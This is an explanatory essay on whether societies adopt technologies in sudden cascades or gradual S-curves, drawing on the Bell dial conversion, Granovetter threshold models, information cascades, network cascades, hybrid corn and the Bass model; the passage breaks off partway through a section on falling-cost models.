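# Does society adopt technology in sudden cascades or gradual curves?

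## What counts as a cascade, a tipping point or a gradual curve

Economists, sociologists and management researchers study the spread of new technologies mainly with adoption curves, which plot the share of a population using a technology over time. The population may consist of people, firms, telephones or power stations. Many adoption curves are S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as few non-users remain. Researchers disagree about what happens in the steep middle. It may mark a point of no return, the ordinary middle of a steady process, or the effect of a new law or a crisis. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part comes from differences in what researchers count and in what words such as "tipping" and "critical" mean in each field.

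The American telephone network shows how much that choice matters. In its first decades, operators connected calls by hand. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and later versions let callers with a rotary dial place their own local calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced the changeover through company archives and thousands of local newspaper articles. Each telephone exchange, the local office that typically served up to 10,000 subscribers, needed two or three years of preparation, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. In the cities that switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent.

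The same events form a slow curve across the whole Bell system, the network that AT&T owned. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in 1919. Dial reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) date the end of the changeover to midnight on June 4, 1978, when machines replaced the operators on Santa Catalina Island, off California. That was almost 60 years after AT&T's first dial telephones and about 90 years after Strowger's invention.

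Both descriptions are accurate. Each telephone exchange switches from manual to dial on a single date, and the share converted by a given year is the share whose date has passed. An adoption curve is therefore a running count of adoption dates. It rises gradually if the dates are scattered over six decades, however abrupt each conversion was, and steeply only if many dates fall close together. Saying that a technology "took over suddenly" means little unless we know whether this refers to a person, an organisation or an industry. To explain sudden adoption at the larger scale, we have to explain why so many dates fell close together.

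### Breadth and depth of adoption

Even with the unit fixed, adoption can be measured by breadth, meaning how many organisations use a technology at all, or by depth, meaning how much of their work each does with it. Feigenbaum and Gross found that 86 of the 100 largest American cities had converted at least one exchange by 1940, which looks like a nearly finished transition. But the figure was 40 percent among the 500 largest cities and about 11 percent in their main sample of 2,922 cities, most of them small. Depth was also limited. Large cities converted piecemeal, so a city could count as an adopter while many of its subscribers still spoke to an operator for every call. Even in converted exchanges, operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

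Breadth and depth of use can grow at very different speeds. Suppose the share of firms using some new software rises from 10 to 80 percent in two years, and each of them does 5 percent of its work with it. A survey that counts users will show an abrupt change, but the share of all work done with the software will rise only from 0.5 to 4 percent, if the firms are of similar size. After that, breadth has little room left to grow, while depth may increase for decades.

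### Thresholds, critical mass and cascades

A threshold is the share of others who must adopt before a person or organisation will. A firm with a threshold of 30 percent waits until three in ten of its peers have adopted, while a firm with a threshold of zero adopts even if none have. Critical mass is the share of adopters in the whole population beyond which adoption continues without further outside help. A tipping point is a level at which a small further change sets off a large, self-reinforcing change that is hard to reverse. That level may be a price, a density of charging stations or a share of adopters. When it is a share of adopters, the tipping point is also a critical mass.

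A cascade is a run of adoptions, each triggered by earlier ones. It can be small or slow. One household may install solar panels because a neighbour did, and the cascade may end there. A practice may also spread from farm to farm across a whole country over forty years and produce a smooth adoption curve. Adoption can therefore be both a cascade and gradual, because "cascade" describes its cause and "gradual" describes the shape of its curve.

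### Why an S-curve is no proof of tipping

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. Write A for the share of adopters and r for a growth rate per year. The curve follows from one rule:

dA/dt = r · A · (1 − A)

New adoption in any short period is proportional to the share of people who already use the technology, A, and to the share who do not, 1 − A. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. The odds of adoption, A/(1 − A), grow at the constant rate r. They rise 81-fold, from 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption to 9 to 1 at 90 percent, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r years.

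If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate r per year, it takes about 8.8 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level when r = 0.5, and 2.2 years when r = 2. The two curves have the same shape, with the faster one compressed in time by a factor of four, though most observers would call the faster one a sudden takeover. The process doesn't change in kind at any positive value of r, since raising r by one percent always shortens the rise by about one percent. At a tipping point, by contrast, a small change in the cause has a large effect.

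The Bell figures show how easily a logistic curve can seem to explain adoption. A curve through 32 percent of telephones on dial in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940 has an r of about 0.12 and takes some 38 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. It reaches 99 percent around 1976, close to when the conversion actually finished. But it also puts 10 percent of telephones on dial by about 1918, before AT&T had installed any. A logistic curve can be drawn through any two rising points, and a match at one end is weak evidence about the process that drove adoption.

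An S-curve can arise without adopters influencing each other. If a technology becomes worth having at different times for different people, and their adoption dates follow a bell curve, the total number of adopters over time forms an S-curve. The Bass model, a standard marketing formula that combines independent adoption with imitation, also produces smooth curves.

### Three tests for a tipping point

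In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reviewed how different sciences use the term "tipping point" and concluded that a real one must have self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence.

Feedback means that adoption breeds adoption. More electric cars, for instance, make it worthwhile to build chargers, and chargers make the next car easier to buy. What counts is the strength of the loop, which Abrams and colleagues express as a gain g, the amount of further change that each unit of change produces on its next trip round:

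Δx(t + 1) = g · Δx(t)

Suppose a subsidy brings in 100 buyers, and each buyer brings in g more on average. If g is 0.5, the first 100 bring in 50 more, who bring in 25, and the total settles at 200. If g is 0.9, the total is 1,000. Both of these cascades die out. The change keeps itself going only when g reaches 1, and it then continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of people left to convert. Evidence that buyers influence one another is common, but it does not establish tipping, because g can still be below 1.

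The threshold in the second test is a property of the whole system, not of a single adopter. Once conditions reach it, a small improvement that would earlier have produced a small response produces a very large one, because the gain has passed 1. The threshold's position depends on several conditions, and Abrams and colleagues list six for electric cars: the price gap with petrol cars, charger density, battery range, the influence of peers, policy incentives and the price of petrol. Where petrol is expensive and incentives are generous, adoption may tip with few chargers. Any single percentage quoted as a technology's tipping point therefore holds only while the other conditions stay the same.

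Hysteresis is the persistence of a change after the push that caused it is removed. For example, once fertiliser run-off has turned a shallow lake murky, managers usually have to cut the nutrients far below the level at which the lake first turned before the water clears. For a technology, the end of a subsidy is a natural test of persistence. If a government subsidises heat pumps until 40 percent of homes have one and then stops, the number in use will hold up for years simply because heat pumps last. New and replacement sales are more informative. If those collapse, the market depended on the subsidy. Persistence also comes in degrees, since people who have gathered on one messaging platform can leave it again if enough of them coordinate.

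The logistic curve meets the first test, feedback, but not the second, a threshold. Its feedback works from the first adopter onwards, and with any positive r even a tiny initial share grows to saturation, so there is no level below which adoption dies out. Abrams and colleagues similarly conclude that smartphones had network feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold. For electric cars, however, their comparison of example systems gives "S-curve" as the sign of threshold behaviour. Electric cars may have a tipping point, but an S-curve isn't enough to show it, because the logistic curve has the same shape without a threshold.

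Some definitions are looser. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) requires change to become self-perpetuating beyond a threshold but allows it to be slow and reversible. Many more technologies meet this definition. The stricter one is more useful for telling rival explanations apart, because it also lets researchers reject a claim of tipping if the change does not persist.

In *Tipping Points*, Lamberson and Page (2012) define a tipping point as a discontinuity between the current and future states of a system. In a direct tip, a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in that same variable. In a contextual tip, it leads to a jump in a different one. If a technology's price fell smoothly for ten years and sales then jumped, that would be a contextual tip. Lamberson and Page argue that contextual tips often make direct ones possible, as when worsening human rights create the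 potential for an uprising. Researchers who track only user numbers may therefore miss the variable that led to a jump in adoption.

### Abrupt, critical and irreversible

People often assume that a fast change also happens at a special point and cannot be undone. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) compared eleven cases, from magnets and epidemics to segregated neighbourhoods and energy systems, and found that these three properties do not typically occur together. They conclude that abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping point.

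The phrase "critical transition" can mean nearly opposite things in physics and in research on ecosystems and climate. Iron becomes magnetic as it cools through a certain temperature. Physicists call this transition critical because, near that temperature, the atoms' magnetic directions become linked over long distances and the metal becomes extremely sensitive to small disturbances. But the magnetisation rises continuously from zero. In research on ecosystems and climate, the phrase usually means an abrupt jump to a distant state. An abrupt change can still be reversible, as when water freezes suddenly into ice but melts again when the heat is put back.

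Krueger and colleagues also describe a material made of many fibres, each of which breaks at a particular stress. As the load on the material rises, fibres break and the remaining ones take up their share. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few failures can bring down the whole bundle without any earlier cascades as a warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds gradually, with no single catastrophic point. At intermediate levels of variation, fibres break in cascades that grow larger as the final collapse approaches. The same feedback can therefore produce sudden or gradual change, depending on how much the parts differ. Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour has the same structure, with people in place of fibres.

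Speed is also relative. Abrams and colleagues call the collapse of an ice sheet over millennia abrupt relative to the formation of an ice cap, though slow relative to a human life. Global Tipping Points uses "abrupt" to mean rapid compared with whatever is driving the change. By that definition, a doubling of sales is less abrupt if prices halve over the same period than if they barely move. Speed also doesn't show whether a change will last. The Bell system took decades to convert, and the change lasted. An employer can move every office onto new software in one morning, but they may all drop it when the instruction lapses.

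### Where the term came from

The mathematics of sudden qualitative change dates from the 1880s, but the term "tipping point" entered social science through research on racial segregation. *Tipping point*, a history of the phrase on the blog Making Science Public, quotes a 1957 *Scientific American* article on white residents who began to move out once the share of Black neighbours passed a "tip point". That share varied between cities and between neighbourhoods. According to Krueger and colleagues, early attempts to find a universal figure failed. Later statistical work found tipping points specific to each city, which were associated with racial attitudes that changed over time.

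Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* popularised the term in 2000, and climate scientists began using it widely from about 2005. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) found 1,718 publications from 1960 to 2016 that used the term, with rapid growth after 2004. Definitions in a smaller set of 71 papers contained 23 distinct features, which did not divide neatly by discipline. Energy and climate policy researchers have since applied the term to society again, hoping to set off rapid shifts to cleaner technology.

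There are three competing explanations for why adoption dates sometimes cluster and sometimes spread out. In the cascade view, adopters wait for one another, so adoption tips once it passes a critical mass. In the gradual view, adopters differ and reorganising work is slow, so the dates spread out and the curve stays smooth, even where it is steep. In the outside-push view, a law, a price change or a crisis makes many adopt at once, regardless of what others do.

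## The case for cascades, in which adopters wait for one another

Many technologies are worth more to each user when other people have them too, or look safer once others have tried them. A supplier gains little from an electronic ordering system that none of its customers use, and a hospital may hold back from a new surgical tool until other hospitals report their results. Potential adopters can all want a technology and still go years without adopting it, because each is waiting for some of the others. Once enough of them adopt it, the rest have a reason to follow, and adoptions that might have been spread over decades happen close together. On this view, a technology can take over suddenly without a new law, a crisis or any change in people's preferences.

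### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He modelled choices between two options where the benefits and drawbacks of each depend on how many other people choose it. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His running example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join. He also meant the model to cover new technologies, and mentioned women in Korean villages who put off using birth control until enough of their neighbours use it.

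Write r(t) for the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) for the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current share will have joined by the next round, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when a round brings in nobody new, which happens where F(r) = r. If 30 percent have joined, and exactly 30 percent have thresholds of 30 percent or less, everyone willing to join at that level already has.

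Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds differ by one step in one person's threshold, yet newspapers, Granovetter remarked, would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Similarly, two industries with almost identical attitudes to a new machine could end up with full adoption in one and a single user in the other, and a survey of average attitudes would not distinguish them.

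A crowd with exactly one person at every threshold is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve. He fixed their mean at 25 and varied their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. When the thresholds all lie close to 25, hardly anyone has one near zero, so almost nobody starts. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about 6 of the 100, then jumps to nearly 100 as the standard deviation passes about 12.2. As the spread widens further, the number falls slowly towards 50, because more people have thresholds too high for them ever to join.

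Plotting F(r) against r, along with the diagonal F(r) = r, shows why the jump happens. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to join than have joined so far, and the riot grows. With a standard deviation below 12.2, the curve crosses the diagonal three times, and a riot that starts from nobody halts at the lowest crossing. As the standard deviation rises, the two lower crossings move towards each other, and at about 12.2 they merge into a single point where the curve only touches the diagonal. Beyond that, the only crossing left is near 100, so nothing halts the riot at the low end. At the point where the curve touches the diagonal, its slope is 1, so each extra rioter brings in exactly one more. This is the same condition as a gain of 1 in the feedback loop that Abrams and colleagues describe.

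When the rule is applied round by round with a standard deviation of 12, participation stops at about 4 percent. With a standard deviation of 13, it reaches 2.7 percent in the first round, 8 percent in the fifth and 15.5 percent in the eighth, then 23, 45 and 94 percent in the next three. Only the number of people who have joined changes between the eighth round and the eleventh. To an observer, a technology that spread like this would seem to sit unused and then take over, even though no separate event had set it off.

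Granovetter admitted that this mathematical account "has no substantive companion". He saw no obvious sociological reason why a slight change in the spread of thresholds should transform the outcome. Chance differences in who enters or leaves the square can be enough to change it. This makes the model a poor tool for explaining any single event, because the decisive difference may be too small for a historian to find. The model does support the cascade view by showing that a large jump in adoption does not need a large cause.

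### Critical mass

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on models of the same kind in the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces them from his papers on racial segregation to his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, where he applied them to faculty seminars, volleyball games, applause and bank runs. If each lecturer attends a seminar only when enough colleagues do, the seminar can stay full or stay empty with the same lecturers in the department. Schelling looked for all the levels at which a group could settle, and his main finding was that there may be several. Granovetter asked which of these levels a group reaches when it starts with no participants.

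In Granovetter's bell-curve crowd with a standard deviation of 12, the three crossings lie at about 4 percent, just under 9 percent and almost 100 percent, and the middle one is the critical mass. Suppose people are choosing whether to use a technology and can later give it up. If a temporary subsidy lifts use to 8 percent, use falls back to about 4 percent once the subsidy ends, but if the subsidy lifts use to 10 percent, use keeps rising to almost 100 percent without further help. Unlike the logistic curve, this kind of process passes all three tests for a tipping point.

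### Increasing returns

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. One explanation for them is that a technology improves, or becomes more useful, as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Engineers improve a technology as they learn from its use, and a technical standard is worth more when others follow it. Suppose a system costs $100,000 and is worth $60,000 to a firm if no other firm uses it, plus $2,000 for each other firm that does. The firm breaks even once 20 others have the system, so its threshold is 20 firms. A firm that would get $80,000 of value as the only user would have a threshold of 10.

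In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how increasing returns affect the competition between two new technologies to replace an old one. In his model, two equally common types of buyer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose the first type gets a value of 10 from A and 6 from B, the second type gets the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Buyers of the second type initially prefer B by 4, so they switch to A once its lead is worth more than 4, which happens when A is more than 4/0.5 = 8 adopters ahead. In general, buyers switch when the lead exceeds their preference gap divided by the gain per adopter.

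Until one technology is nine sales ahead, each buyer takes the one they naturally prefer, and A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each sale. After that, buyers of both types choose the leader, and its lead grows with every sale. From a level start, it takes 81 buyers on average for one technology to get nine ahead. Somebody who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

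The winner may also be the worse of the two technologies. Suppose now that all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and that B is worth 9 plus 0.3 for each. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 39 if all 100 buyers had chosen it. A buyer who switches to B alone gets only 9, and the subsidy needed to persuade a buyer to switch grows with each sale of A. Arthur gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Christopher Sholes arranged it in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming, and it stayed in use after that problem was gone because employers had bought it and typists had learned it. Some economists doubt that costly mistakes of this kind usually last, since whoever corrects one can profit.

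Arthur's model is better at explaining why a choice becomes hard to reverse than why adoption is delayed for a long time. Its buyers cannot wait, because their old machines have worn out. Real firms can often keep their old equipment, and for them increasing returns can produce both a long delay and a sudden jump in adoption. The technology already in use has a lead, as A does in the example, so even a better one may attract no buyers until a large enough group switches together.

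### Information cascades

People may also wait because they don't know whether a technology works, and treat other people's choices as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that an entire population can end up copying a handful of people for this reason, even if everyone is rational. The paper defines an informational cascade as a situation in which each person does best to follow those who went before, regardless of their own information, so not every run of adoptions is one.

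In their worked example, a technology costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. People decide one after another. Each has a private clue to the technology's value that is correct with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues. The first person follows their clue. The second does the same if their clue agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it disagrees. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even if their own clue points to a value of 0, because the two adoptions outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after them. Two early rejections can shut out a good technology in the same way.

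If the technology is in fact good, the long-run probability that people settle on adopting it is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

When p is 0.75, this comes to 0.81, and in the remaining 19 percent of cases everyone keeps rejecting a good technology. Someone who relied only on their own clue would be right 75 percent of the time. A population of thousands therefore does little better than one person, even though their pooled clues would show whether the technology is good.

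Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed to hybrid corn, which Iowa farmers took up between 1928 and 1941, as a possible case. Interviews showed that farmers planted the seed an average of nine years after first hearing of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues read this as a cascade of rejection that ended when better evidence about the seed arrived. The long wait fits their theory, but farmers could have waited just as long on average without copying anyone if their land differed and the seed became worthwhile for them in different years.

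Cascades of this kind break easily. However many people have joined, their choices reflect only what the first few knew, so one modest public report can be enough to make people rely on their own judgement again. In the example with p at 0.75, the chance of ending in the right cascade rises from 0.81 to 0.98 if about ten public reports reach every thousand people. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later because the villagers disliked its taste. With increasing returns, by contrast, each new adopter makes a reversal less likely, so how long a cascade lasts depends on whether people were waiting for others to join or for evidence.

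### Cascades on networks

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone responds to the whole crowd. Real firms and households watch a limited number of others, and they can't respond to adoption they don't see. Women who use contraception in secret, for example, don't reassure neighbours who are waiting for others to go first. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, almost any social structure broke the chain in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, which usually ended with one rioter instead of 100.

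The sociologist Duncan Watts asked when a single adopter can set off a very large cascade. In his model, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), each person adopts once the fraction of their neighbours who have adopted reaches that person's threshold. One adopting neighbour is enough for a person with k neighbours if their threshold is 1/k or less, and Watts called such people vulnerable. Someone with a threshold of 18 percent is vulnerable if they have five neighbours, because one in five is 20 percent, but not if they have six, because one in six is less than 17 percent.

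A large cascade can start from one adopter only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. For random networks this requires

Σ k(k − 1) · ρ(k) · p(k) > z

where p(k) is the share of people with k neighbours, ρ(k) is the share of those people who are vulnerable, z is the average number of neighbours, and the sum runs over all values of k. The factor k − 1 counts the further people whom a newly converted neighbour can influence. Dividing both sides by z gives the average number of new links along which adoption can travel each time it reaches someone, and this number has to exceed 1. It is the gain condition once more, adapted to people who see only their neighbours.

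The condition fails in networks that are too sparse or too dense. Adoption can't reach many people if there are too few links, and if there are too many, a single adopter is too small a fraction of anyone's contacts to persuade them. If everyone adopts once 18 percent of their neighbours have, large cascades occur only when people have between one and about six neighbours on average. Just below the upper limit, nearly every first adopter has no effect, but very occasionally one converts almost the entire network. Watts saw this happen once in a set of 1,000 trials, and nothing distinguished that adopter from the others beforehand. He noted that he had no data on the sizes of real cascades to check such results against.

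Above the upper limit, one adopter cannot start a cascade, but a large group can. *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule* (Whitney, 2009) simulated 4,500 people with an average of 11.5 neighbours and thresholds between a fifth and a quarter. Starting groups of about 215 people, just under 5 percent, sometimes converted the whole network, while somewhat smaller groups never did and somewhat larger ones always did. In some cascades, the number of new adopters per round fell almost to zero over many rounds before it surged. The running total of adopters still followed an ordinary S-curve, so a smooth adoption curve is not evidence against a critical mass.

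### Firms that copy winners

These models don't specify whom adopters copy. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) compared several possibilities in a simulation of 1,000 firms choosing whether to adopt a digital technology. Each firm observed about four others. Traditional firms grew by an average of 15 percent per period and digital firms by 150 percent, though growth varied widely between firms. Almirall and colleagues counted a run as a cascade only if at least half of the firms ended up digital and adoption took no more than 45 of the 100 periods to rise from 10 to 50 percent.

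Adoption took off in the simulation only when firms responded to the success of their digital neighbours as well as their number. When each firm had a fixed chance of adopting in every period, whatever its neighbours did, adoption rose slowly to about half. When firms adopted once enough of their neighbours had, adoption hardly moved from the 1 percent who started with the technology. In a third version, firms looked only at neighbours who were doing better than they were, and adopted when enough of those were digital. This produced a cascade in 99 percent of runs, and adoption typically reached 90 percent.

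The technology also had to be far better than what it replaced. In runs where digital firms' results varied less, there were no cascades when digital firms grew 1.5 times as fast as traditional ones. When they grew twice as fast, which most managers would consider a great success, only 8 percent of runs produced a cascade. The share rose to 60 percent at three times the growth rate and 89 percent at five times.

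The distribution of thresholds mattered much as it did in Granovetter's crowds. When every firm had the average threshold of 70 percent, 20 percent of runs produced a cascade. When Almirall and colleagues gave 5 percent of the firms low thresholds and raised the others' to keep the average the same, 86 percent of runs did. The position of the first adopters also mattered. Cascades followed in 47 percent of runs when the first adopters were scattered at random, 86 percent when they were the best-connected firms, and 16 percent when they were all in one cluster.

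The failure of plain copying is weaker evidence than it seems. When only 1 percent of all firms have started, firms with an average threshold of 70 percent will rarely find that many adopters among their neighbours. Granovetter's examples show that plain copying can spread through a crowd with lower thresholds. Almirall and colleagues deliberately chose settings at the edge between cascade and no cascade, and did not fit the model to data on real firms. Each firm also had only four neighbours, so one successful example was often enough to persuade it. When firms needed at least two examples, the cascades disappeared. In more realistic neighbourhoods of 20 to 50 firms, cascades could still occur under that requirement, but only if more firms had the technology at the start. The simulation is best read as a list of conditions that a real cascade among firms might need, of which the size of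 the advantage is the easiest to check.

### The objection that nobody observes thresholds

All of these results depend on thresholds that the modeller has chosen. Critics object that, after the fact, a modeller can find thresholds to fit almost any history of adoption. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, raised this objection to cascade explanations of the Arab Spring uprisings, which held that people had long hidden their opposition and expressed it openly once others did. Slee argued that before an uprising, nobody can tell a nation of secret dissenters from one of contented citizens. Similarly, before a technology is adopted, a market just short of critical mass looks the same as one in which nobody wants the product.

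Slee also objected that modellers who place individuals on a network have assumed, rather than discovered, that personal links drive events. Such models tend to leave out institutions because they are hard to represent, which is a serious omission when the subject is technology. When the Bell system converted a telephone exchange to dial, thousands of subscribers changed over in minutes without waiting for their neighbours to do so first.

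Granovetter conceded that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, but compared them to demand curves, which economists use even though they rarely observe how much a particular person would buy at every price. Economists infer the curves from buyers' characteristics and from what happens in markets, and mostly need to know how far conditions can shift before the outcome changes. Researchers could similarly infer villagers' thresholds from the order in which they adopted something, relate those thresholds to age or education, and use the result to predict adoption in other villages. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 of them to predict the other five. Granovetter reported that the method did worse than ordinary statistics when personal characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better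 when they explained more. But some of those characteristics could not have been known before the period began, so the successful predictions were not true forecasts.

The comparison with demand curves is only partly convincing. Prices change often and people buy bread every week, so economists see the same buyers respond many times. A firm usually adopts a given technology once, and Granovetter held that a person's threshold is specific to one situation. The reply therefore shows that thresholds could be measured in principle, and researchers have since looked for them in experiments and field data.

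Granovetter also wrote that finding almost everyone's threshold at either 0 or 100 percent would count against his model, because it would mean people were not responding to one another. He borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins. Most of them are reacting to the rain, though Granovetter suspected that a few look around first. The umbrellas go up one after another in either case, so researchers cannot tell from the order of adoption whether anyone was waiting for others. They need to know what people would have done if the others had kept their umbrellas closed.

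## The case for gradual curves, in which adopters differ and reorganisation is slow

The people in Weber's umbrella example could open their umbrellas one after another without watching each other, because some mind the rain more and some have to search their bags first. Technologies may spread in the same way. A new machine can be profitable for one firm ten years before it is for another, and a firm that wants the machine may need years to reorganise its work around it. Economists who favour this explanation can accept that adopters influence one another, but they deny that adoption needs a critical mass.

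### Hybrid corn

Seed producers make hybrid corn seed by crossing inbred lines, and it grows into a more vigorous crop than ordinary seed. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross asked why some farmers had adopted it at least ten years before others. Ryan had his research assistant, Gross, interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

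Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information* reports that a core of innovative farmers tried the seed first, and their neighbours followed after seeing how well it grew. This is social learning, in which people adopt a technology once earlier adopters' results convince them that it is worth adopting. Social learning doesn't clearly favour the gradual view. Young's *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2006) showed that it can follow the same equation as Granovetter's threshold model, because a more sceptical farmer needs to see more good results before adopting. Depending on how sceptical people are at the start, adoption can speed up as it spreads or die out.

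The sociologist Everett Rogers built on this research in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, sorting adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. He assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divided it at fixed distances from the average date. Innovators are therefore always the first 2.5 percent, early adopters the next 13.5 percent, the two majorities 34 percent each, and laggards the last 16 percent. These percentages follow from the definition, so they are not evidence that anything special happens to a technology at 2.5 or 16 percent adoption.

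While Ryan and Gross compared farmers, the economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), compared regions. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in 31 states, and in 132 smaller districts within them:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share in year t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, b is the growth rate, and a sets the date of the rise. In Iowa, hybrids rose from 6 percent of corn land in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. The fitted b for Iowa is 1.02, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling took 4.3 years. Georgia reached the 10 percent mark about 12 years after Iowa. Its b was 0.50, so the same rise took 8.8 years. In Tennessee it took almost 13 years.

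Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced these differences mostly to profit. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added the most where yields were already high. A 15 percent increase adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. This gain per acre, together with the acres of corn on each farm, explained a large fraction of the variation in how fast areas adopted hybrids. The starting dates depended on seed producers, who had to breed hybrids for each locality and went first to the areas where they expected to sell most. Good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers who looked slow to adopt had had no suitable hybrids to plant. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, use levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because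 hybrids were not profitable on the poorer land.

Profit explains why Iowa adopted hybrid corn faster than Georgia, but it is less useful for explaining why Iowa took five years instead of one. Griliches also tried to explain year-to-year changes in adoption using corn prices, seed prices and the recent performance of hybrids, but the upward trend was so strong that none of these factors explained anything significant beyond it. He argued that farmers doubted the new seed and needed time to convince themselves, and that a large advantage becomes clear sooner than a small one. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them, so adoption was gradual even on a single farm.

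Griliches also discarded observations below 5 percent and above 95 percent of the ceiling, because percentage errors are large there, so the data he fitted could not have shown a critical mass at 3 percent. He regarded the logistic curve as a summary only a little more sophisticated than an average. Young cites a 1980 reanalysis that found a better fit with the Gompertz curve, which is lopsided and approaches its ceiling more slowly.

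### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass combined independent adoption with contagion, which is spread in which people adopt after contact with someone who already has. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, published in 1969, he assumed that the chance of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. If A is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted, those who haven't yet adopted do so at the rate

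p + q · A

The constant p covers advertising and people's own judgement, and q measures the pull of existing users. Since the people still to adopt make up a share 1 − A, the adoption curve grows at

dA/dt = (p + q · A) · (1 − A)

With p at zero, this is the logistic curve with q as its growth rate. With q at zero, sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on. If q is larger than p, sales rise to a peak and then decline. Starting from no adopters, the time needed to reach any share A is

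t = ln[(1 + (q/p) · A) / (1 − A)] / (p + q)

and sales peak at ln(q/p)/(p + q).

If a household appliance has p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, eventual buyers who don't yet own one buy at a rate of 3 percent a year at launch and 22 percent a year once half of all eventual buyers have one. Sales peak after 6.2 years, and adoption rises gradually, taking about 9.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

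A product that hardly anyone buys unprompted but that users recommend eagerly might have p = 0.001 and q = 0.8. After three years, only 1.2 percent of its eventual buyers have it, and an investor might reasonably write it off. Adoption takes 5.6 years to reach 10 percent, then another 5.5 to reach 90 percent. The Bass model has no critical mass, for the same reason that the logistic curve has none, even though the product looks as if it has crossed a tipping point. Doubling p to 0.002 means adoption reaches 10 percent only about ten months sooner, whereas a much smaller change in the spread of thresholds transformed the outcome in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd.

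In the Bass model, each additional user makes everyone else slightly more likely to adopt, whereas in threshold models people wait until enough others have adopted. Social influence can therefore be strong, and adoption can rise quickly, without a tipping point.

Bass tested the formula on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well, though fitting it to past sales is much easier than forecasting future ones. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn point out in *The Bass Model* that most such data come from products that succeeded, and that researchers know little about the sales of those that failed. This weakens the case against critical mass in particular, because a product that stalled because it never reached critical mass would usually be missing from the sample, and the survivors would all show complete, smooth curves.

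### Falling costs without social influence

Young also describes a model without any social influence, which he credits to the economist Paul David among others. People differ in what a technology is worth to them, and its cost falls over time. Each person adopts once the cost drops below their own benefit. If c(t) is the cost in year t, the adoption curve is

A(t) = the share of people whose benefit exceeds c(t)

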